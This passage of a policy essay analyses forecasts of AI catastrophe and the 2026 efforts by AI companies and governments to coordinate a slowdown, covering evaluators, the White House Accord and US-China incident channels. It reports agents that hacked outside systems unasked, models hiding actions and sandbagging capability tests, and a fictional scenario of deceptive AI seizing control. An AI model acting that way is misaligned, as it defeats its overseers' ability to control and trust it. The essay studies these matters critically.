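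How much the gap between forecasts matters depends on what the decision-maker could lose. In the game between two developers, joint waiting becomes an equilibrium when the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss is more than 4. That requires a loss above 20 if the chance is 20%, and above 3,333 if it is 0.12%. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. A government that counted every death might well agree. A company that counted only its own losses, and put them at 100, would deploy at 1% but wait at 25% if its rival also waited.

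### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had been resolved. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

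| Test of AI systems | Chance experts gave to the actual result | Chance superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Superforecasters had also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

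These errors about the speed of AI progress need not change a sceptic's estimate of extinction risk much, since Rosenberg and colleagues had found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. The institute's check scored old forecasts and did not collect new estimates of extinction risk, so we can't tell from it whether opinion on the danger has changed. The institute also supplied forecasts for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but these concern capabilities too.

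### A report that governments support but don't approve

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent in AI to the climate panel's assessments. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback and left the writers full discretion over the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers, so rival companies have at least commented on the same assessment.

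China, the European Union and the United Kingdom nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The United States, home of most leading AI companies, backed the first edition in 2025 and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to support the final version.

The United Nations has since set up a panel of its own. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Newsday reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

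| | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Mostly unpaid scientists | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| What governments do with the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Have no power to review or approve it |
| Position of the United States | Ordered its own withdrawal in 2026 | Backed only the 2025 edition | Voted against the appointments |

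AI scientists chose independence over line-by-line government approval, which would have made it common knowledge which findings each government accepts. The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of its chair, so readers can't tell which of its findings the Chinese or British government accepts.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the chance. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability, though the length of tasks that AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every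 seven months since 2019.

The paper gives no probability of loss of control. It reports that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes implausible. It also notes that it is hard to say how capable a system must be before the risk justifies compulsory measures. Players in the laboratory games failed to cooperate when the threshold was much less vague than this.

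### One incident, two readings

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", as Bengio put it. Sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for roughly this kind of evidence.

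The panel's brief, however, supports two lessons. The more obvious is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the more serious is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A company that wants to keep developing AI can accept every fact in the brief and respond only by fixing its security. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, though it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio taking a similar position in July, when he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew.

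Bengio signed both 2023 warnings, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so these documents don't confirm one another as independent studies would. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. A reluctant rival could cite these ties as an excuse to ignore the findings, even though the ties don't make the findings wrong.

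### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The panels avoid specific predictions about catastrophe, but the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in California, has published a very specific one. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that an essay he wrote in 2021 about the next five years read, several years later, like a slightly garbled history of them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, so this assessment is not neutral.

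Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. They drew on trends in AI progress, wargames, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

In the story, AI systems take over AI research at an American company whose Chinese rival is only months behind. Researchers then find signs that their system is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company rebuilds the system so people can monitor it and keeps its lead, but a small group gains enormous power.

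JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, which shows only that it reached a senior official. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a better future, but a reader struck by the United States' narrow lead over China could just as easily decide that the country should hurry.

The date in the title caused confusion. Kokotajlo told a reporter that AI would probably be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so" (The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025)). In November 2025 the project added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 8%, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. By the end of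 2025 Kokotajlo's own forecast was around 2030. Critics can present such revisions as a retreat, as they did when forecasts of nuclear winter were revised to nuclear autumn.

The model behind the dates also drew criticism. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 months, however short the initial tasks are. A physicist who blogs as titotal argued in June 2025 that assumptions like this one, more than the data, produced the early dates. The project has since replaced the model.

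In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. Supplements cover verification, secret AI projects and how the deal might decay, which are parts of the problem that a forecast of disaster leaves out.

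Some readers found the plan too optimistic. One objection is that governments rarely give a foreign danger the steady attention the plan assumes. Even at the height of the Cold War, domestic conflicts dominated much of American politics. Combining a forecast with a plan can also make the forecast less credible to people who oppose the plan. Sagan attached a call for arms cuts of more than 90% to his forecast of nuclear winter, which gave officials who rejected the cuts a reason to doubt the science. A government that dislikes the deal in *AI 2040* could likewise doubt the project's forecasts.

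### Why AI is harder to model than soot or sulphur

The scientists who forecast nuclear winter disagreed about the amount of smoke, but they agreed that smoke blocks sunlight. AI experts don't agree on which abilities a system would need to escape control, or how likely it would be to use them. Differences at each step can multiply into much larger differences in the result. Suppose two people accept the same three conditions for loss of control and multiply their chances together. If one gives each condition a 63% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the result is 25%. If the other gives each a 10% chance, the result is 0.1%. These two results match the median starting forecasts of the worried participants and the sceptics in the 2023 study.

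RAINS could narrow such disagreements because governments supplied measurements that others could check. Researchers studying nuclear winter could learn from volcanic eruptions and large fires, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Most research on the accuracy of human forecasters covers events up to two years ahead, so it helps little with a question about 2100. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

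The evidence can also mislead. Sampling a lake doesn't change its acidity, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Two companies that shared all their test results could therefore agree on a figure that was wrong for both companies' models.

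People on every side have interests that could bias their forecasts. Company heads gain if their rivals slow down, safety researchers depend on donors who worry about AI, and the owners of AI companies lose money if governments believe the warnings. But an interested party sometimes makes a forecast more convincing to its own side, as DuPont's scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel did. AI companies could give their safety researchers a similar role in a joint assessment, if those researchers were free to report what they found.

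Agreeing in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind may be the most realistic form of shared forecast. The 2023 study already lists such evidence for 22 people, and its organisers have a reason to ask them again after the breach at Hugging Face. If the sceptics' estimates have barely changed since, a warning event of that size is probably too small to bring rivals to a common view of the danger.

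## The 2026 calls by rival AI companies to slow down together

Forecasters still disagree about how dangerous AI is, but in September 2026 the heads of the four biggest AI labs publicly agreed that they should slow down. This case bears more directly than any other on whether a shared forecast can restrain AI developers, because the people who wrote and endorsed the warning also decide how fast their companies develop AI.

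### The employees' statement

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

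The following month, employees of Anthropic and its rivals published Pacing the Frontier, which had 1,171 signatories in an early count and 1,386 by September. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked for an international effort, with US support, to develop those tools.

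So the statement combined a forecast of shared loss with an explanation of why the forecast would not be enough. It also partly met the second condition, belief about the rival, because the names are public. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI can see that Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder of Google DeepMind signed the same text. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, which makes the statement better evidence of what OpenAI's management accepted but weaker evidence that its staff were independently alarmed.

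The signatories gave up nothing by signing, and they disagreed about who should act first. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the idea would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for slowing down. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from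 current models about what can go wrong. Amodei now believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two and used it to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

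The July swarm did little economic damage, but Amodei thought one with the same disposition and greater abilities could do far more. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers run by a single controller. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without safeguards. He gave no probability for this forecast.

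His plan has three steps, which he thought companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
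3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps require partners. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so he was asking for much less than the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

According to Berkowitz, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but had pointedly not joined the industry-wide calls for a slowdown that came before Amodei's. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

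Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. In 2026 they also endorsed a course of action, which is a real advance. But in these short posts nobody accepted the forecast of a botnet, named a rate of progress, or gave up a particular model. Someone who thought Amodei's forecast was exaggerated could have written any of the three posts.

### The forecast and the breach

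Amodei's two reasons depend on each other. The breach was evidence of how AI agents might behave, and the acceleration was his evidence of how capable they would soon be. Without the forecast, the breach looks like an embarrassing security failure at one company. The forecast, in turn, would have relied on a tendency that researchers had seen mostly in tests if the breach hadn't happened. Readers therefore can't tell from his essay how much each reason contributed, but the order of events elsewhere gives some idea.

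Anthropic called for a pause mechanism nearly seven weeks before OpenAI revealed the breach on 21 July, so the call must have rested on a forecast and on what Anthropic had seen of its own models' abilities. In April, for example, the company had disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. The employees' statement likewise concerns automated research and does not mention the breach. Both forecasts led people to make requests, but neither led a company to stop anything.

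OpenAI's behaviour suggests the opposite. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). After the breach, Altman said it was the first security failure he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The same managers apparently responded much more to the breach than to their own staff's warnings. The comparison is imperfect because the warnings concerned security rather than worldwide catastrophe, but it is the best available evidence on whether warnings or actual events lead a company to make sacrifices.

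The breach also gave the rivals a shared piece of evidence. Amodei asked every leading company to act as if the breach had happened to it, and disclosed that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. A company can dismiss a competitor's forecast as a tactic, but OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent an accident that embarrassed it.

Even a company that accepts the botnet forecast may not have enough reason to slow down. If the damage came to $300 billion and one AI company bore 1% of it, that company would lose $3 billion, or about 0.2% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September. Falling behind its rivals could cost it far more. Everyone who uses the internet would suffer, but most of the loss would fall on people outside the race. Lawsuits could change this by making the company pay for damage to others, and OpenAI already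 faces a class action over the July breach.

### Elections, laws and stock markets

Besides the forecast and the breach, the companies faced public alarm that September. Huamani and Chan report that the consensus followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI threatened humanity. His warning set off the alarm, which may explain why four company heads who rarely agree all spoke on the same day. The statements of June and July came before it and must have had other causes.

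Politics may also explain the timing. The essay came 52 days before the congressional elections. Members of Congress were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

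The calls continued after the vote on 3 November, which suggests they were not only an election tactic. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators two weeks after the vote, and Amodei published a second essay that went further than the first. Fear of legislation could still explain the calls, though. The Democrats' victory made strict laws more likely, so a company that feared them had as much reason to keep talking about safety in December as in September.

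The companies' stock market plans are harder to interpret. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay probably didn't cause the decision. Delaying is a sacrifice for a company that needs capital, but a smaller one if it can raise the money elsewhere, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic kept preparing to go public. In a leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

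That warning is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks and may be sued if they don't. Still, a company worried only about its share price would have had little reason to advocate slower growth just before going public. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market had become tied to expectations about AI, so investors had a lot to lose from a slowdown.

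These motives are compatible. Much of the political pressure came from the same breach and warnings that the company heads cited, so a forecast could have influenced the companies indirectly, by frightening voters and legislators whom they then had to satisfy. DuPont's managers were in a similar position in 1988, when they expected new findings on ozone to bring stricter rules.

### Sacks's dare and the antitrust suit

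Sceptics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by burdening smaller competitors. On 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

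The charge has some basis. Amodei wanted governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's first step, and a large company can absorb the cost of resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But Sacks's test can't show whether a company that keeps racing is sincere, because in a coordination game, even a company that fully believes the forecast should race if it expects its rivals to.

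However, Sacks had challenged the two companies together, and each had just heard the other ask for a slower pace, so mistrust is a weaker excuse. They could have tried something small and reversible, such as a series of short pauses, which Jervis's reasoning supports for rivals who don't trust each other.

Antitrust law gave them another excuse. By 21 September they faced a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for their products (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts usually want evidence of an agreement, because rivals may behave alike for separate reasons. Four public endorsements in one day may not amount to an agreement, but a joint limit on training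 almost certainly would. Sacks was therefore daring the companies to do roughly what the plaintiffs accuse them of.

The suit directly affects the payoff condition. Successful antitrust plaintiffs in the United States can collect three times their losses, so the suit makes joint restraint more expensive than in any of the formal models. It may also make the companies' lawyers wary of private conversations in which rivals could learn how seriously the others take the danger.

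Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, while Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would require government support. Both could be right, since each company can let evaluators in or postpone a model by itself, but a shared limit on the pace of development needs an agreement.

### The White House Accord

The government later supported the companies on safety checks but not on slowing down. On 29 September President Trump met the companies' leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had not joined the 12 September endorsements.

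The accord fits on one page. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main terms. Each company will set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to test whether they work, and create a board committee to consider the internal and external auditors' findings. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment and stop models from hacking into other systems. The accord leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law "over time".

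None of these reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology and described a race in which there would be no second place.

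Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Sacks treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". A signatory who saw the accord as a first step towards pacing would expect the others to slow down later, while one who saw it as the whole bargain would expect them to keep racing under better supervision. The text allows either reading, so signing it together gave the companies little common knowledge about whether they would slow down.

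A board committee could still be useful. In the formal models, each company is a single player, but the reported warnings at OpenAI came from inside the company and reached only its executives. Directors who receive an outside auditor's findings would hear such warnings, even if they did not act on them.

### What the evaluators can see

The companies' strongest promise was to let outside evaluators work on site, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Amodei's plan would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

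On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. The table compares the original proposal with what OpenAI agreed to.

| Proposal in September | Agreements in November |
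|---|---|
| Ongoing access | A first phase; Apollo's team of six stays for four months |
| Access like an employee's | Access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs |
| Check whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Assess particular questions about alignment and monitoring |
| Report incidents | Publish findings, subject to rules on confidential information |

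Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

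METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires less than the pledge, though the choice of words may be innocent. If a company can keep the weaker promise and let the stronger one lapse, a joint agreement with modest terms can lower what rivals expect of each other.

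A more basic limitation is that these evaluators do not measure speed. Apollo, for instance, will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. All four could be true of a company that was developing AI as fast as it could. To verify pacing, an evaluator would need to know which training runs the company had started, which it had postponed, and how quickly its unreleased models were improving. Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion that evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain depends on evaluators having this kind of information.

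### A speed limit and the trouble with measuring speed

In a second essay on the subject, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei lists five elements he thinks any effective American law should contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and provisions for pacing the frontier more generally.

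In the first essay, the speed limit was the hardest of several possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries, but in the second it was part of a domestic law, which Congress could pass without any foreign government's consent. Amodei argued that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and he also favoured restricting China by other means.

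He also opposed a federal law that would broadly prevent states from passing stricter rules or weaken companies' liability for harm. This fits poorly with regulatory capture, since an industry that wants comfortable rules usually prefers a single lenient federal standard. The provisions Anthropic's lobbyists accept in bills would be better evidence than an essay. His position on liability could matter more than it appears, because liability would make a company bear more of the damage that would otherwise fall on other people in the botnet forecast.

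Amodei described another way for restraint to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This can work even if rivals don't believe a forecast, as long as they want the same engineers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages its rivals to race too. The evidence from the evaluators is mixed. OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's practice, but delivered a more limited version.

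A joint limit on the pace of AI development requires an agreed way to measure that pace. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that by 8 December, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed on how to measure progress and when to slow down. In November, OpenAI had released figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

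How progress is measured could determine whether a limit restrains anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in six months a company's perplexity score, where lower is better, falls from 5 to 4.8, while the tasks its agents can finish alone grow from 10 hours of human work to 20. Progress is 4% by the first measure and 100% by the second. A limit of 10% every six months would not restrain the company under the first measure but would stop it early under the second. Each company would prefer a measure by which it was already progressing slowly.

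Even if the companies agreed on a measure, they would still have to decide when to slow down. Like the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game with an uncertain threshold, they do not know exactly where the danger begins. Data on past progress can show how fast they are approaching it, but not how far away it is.

### Whether any company has slowed

The table sets out whether each of the companies' actions departed from its earlier course, and what most likely prompted it.

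| Action in 2026 | Departure from earlier course | Most likely immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses model training, July | Yes, for a time | The breach |
| OpenAI puts off selling shares, September | Yes | Safety work, according to Altman |
| Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, September | Yes, but the promise doesn't limit its speed | The forecast and the breach together |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model, 28 September | Yes, for one model | Safety concerns about that model |
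| Six companies sign the White House Accord, September | Partly, since some already did what it asks | Political pressure |
| OpenAI admits evaluators, November | Yes, but the agreements don't limit its speed | The accord, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI's two interruptions come closest to restraint. The day after the second, Altman described the policy behind them on television: "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." Rugaber and colleagues don't report which models OpenAI had decided not to train. The same day, at its annual developer event, the company introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

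There is no public evidence that any company's overall rate of progress has fallen. A slowdown might be hard to detect, because Amodei expects that progress under pacing "will still seem fast". Suppose that AI's abilities have been doubling every four months, and that automated research would soon cut this to two. A company that held itself to a doubling every three months would be progressing much more slowly than it could, but outsiders would still see its progress speed up.

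A rival looking for reassurance would face the same problem. It would see the company's models improving faster than before and could easily conclude that the September promise had been empty. To learn otherwise, it would need the company's own projections of how fast the company could have gone, and a company that hopes its rivals will slow down has a motive to exaggerate those. Evaluators with access to internal plans could check the projections against the computing power and staff the company had set aside, but so far their agreements with OpenAI don't appear to include that task.

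## Shared warnings between the United States and China

When the heads of four American AI companies called for a slower pace, they left open what Chinese companies would do. An American company that slows down may lose ground to Chinese competitors, which American law does not bind. Experts and officials in the two countries do exchange warnings about AI, and since 2024 their leaders have endorsed some of the same principles. The two countries have made the most progress on preventing an accident from turning into a war.

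### Experts who plan for accidents

The longest-running exchange is unofficial. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began bringing together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II". The participants advise governments but do not speak for them.

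Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the two teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Over the next 17 months they added only ten terms.

In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes the scenarios behind them. In one, an AI system from one country interferes with the other's nuclear command network. The system may have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by a hacker, but the targeted government can't tell whether its rival ordered the interference, and may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In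 another, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Both scenarios resemble the false alarms in Schelling's account of warning systems, but leave much less time to find the mistake.

Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, a government whose officers approve every target and one whose officers can only switch the system off might both claim to be complying.

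Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

### Whether anyone would answer the hotline

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing military hotline is. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about what American officials considered a Chinese spy balloon. Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". In the scenarios that worry Jiang, a government has only minutes to respond. A new hotline would therefore help only if Beijing let a duty officer send certain messages without first getting approval, which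 would go against the hierarchy Freeman describes.

Even a prompt answer might not reassure the other side, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The answer would be more credible if the sender did something the other side could observe, such as shutting down the system responsible.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The two countries may already have had an incident of roughly this kind. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an American intelligence report falsely stated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells this CNN story and adds that an analyst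 at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force.

The story rests on unnamed sources, and Biddle's title overstates the facts he cites, since a plan to intercept one ship falls short of a war. But if the account is right, it exposes a weakness in the principle of human control. An analyst used the model and officers made the plans, and the danger came from their trust in what it wrote. A call to Beijing might have cleared up the mistake, but only if the Americans had believed the answer.

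### Warnings that scientists have signed together

Scientists from the two countries have jointly warned of dangers worse than a misread cyberattack. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS lists four meetings, each with a statement. Participants called for global action on AI safety at Oxford in 2023, recommended red lines for AI development in Beijing in 2024, and described AI safety as a "global public good" in Venice later that year. In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

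According to IDAIS, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua, signed the first three statements, and the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed the second and third. One of the Beijing red lines would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. That rule comes much closer to limiting the speed of development than anything the two governments have agreed to.

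In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to jointly warn of nuclear weapons. Agreement among researchers is weak evidence of what their governments believe, as it was when Soviet and American scientists studied nuclear winter.

The Chinese scientists are at least close to their government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. Yao has warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". According to MIRI's collection of his statements, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed both 2023 warnings, including the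 letter that asked for a pause. MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, sought out encouraging quotations, so its collection shows that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

These scientists also speak to American politicians. On 30 April 2026, Xue and Max Tegmark of MIT jointly warned of existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the meeting, was already largely convinced of these risks.

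### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments had held talks on AI that May, but then held none for more than two years. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that helps run the Track II dialogue.

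Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The two sides then agreed on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these as the seventh of eight items. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

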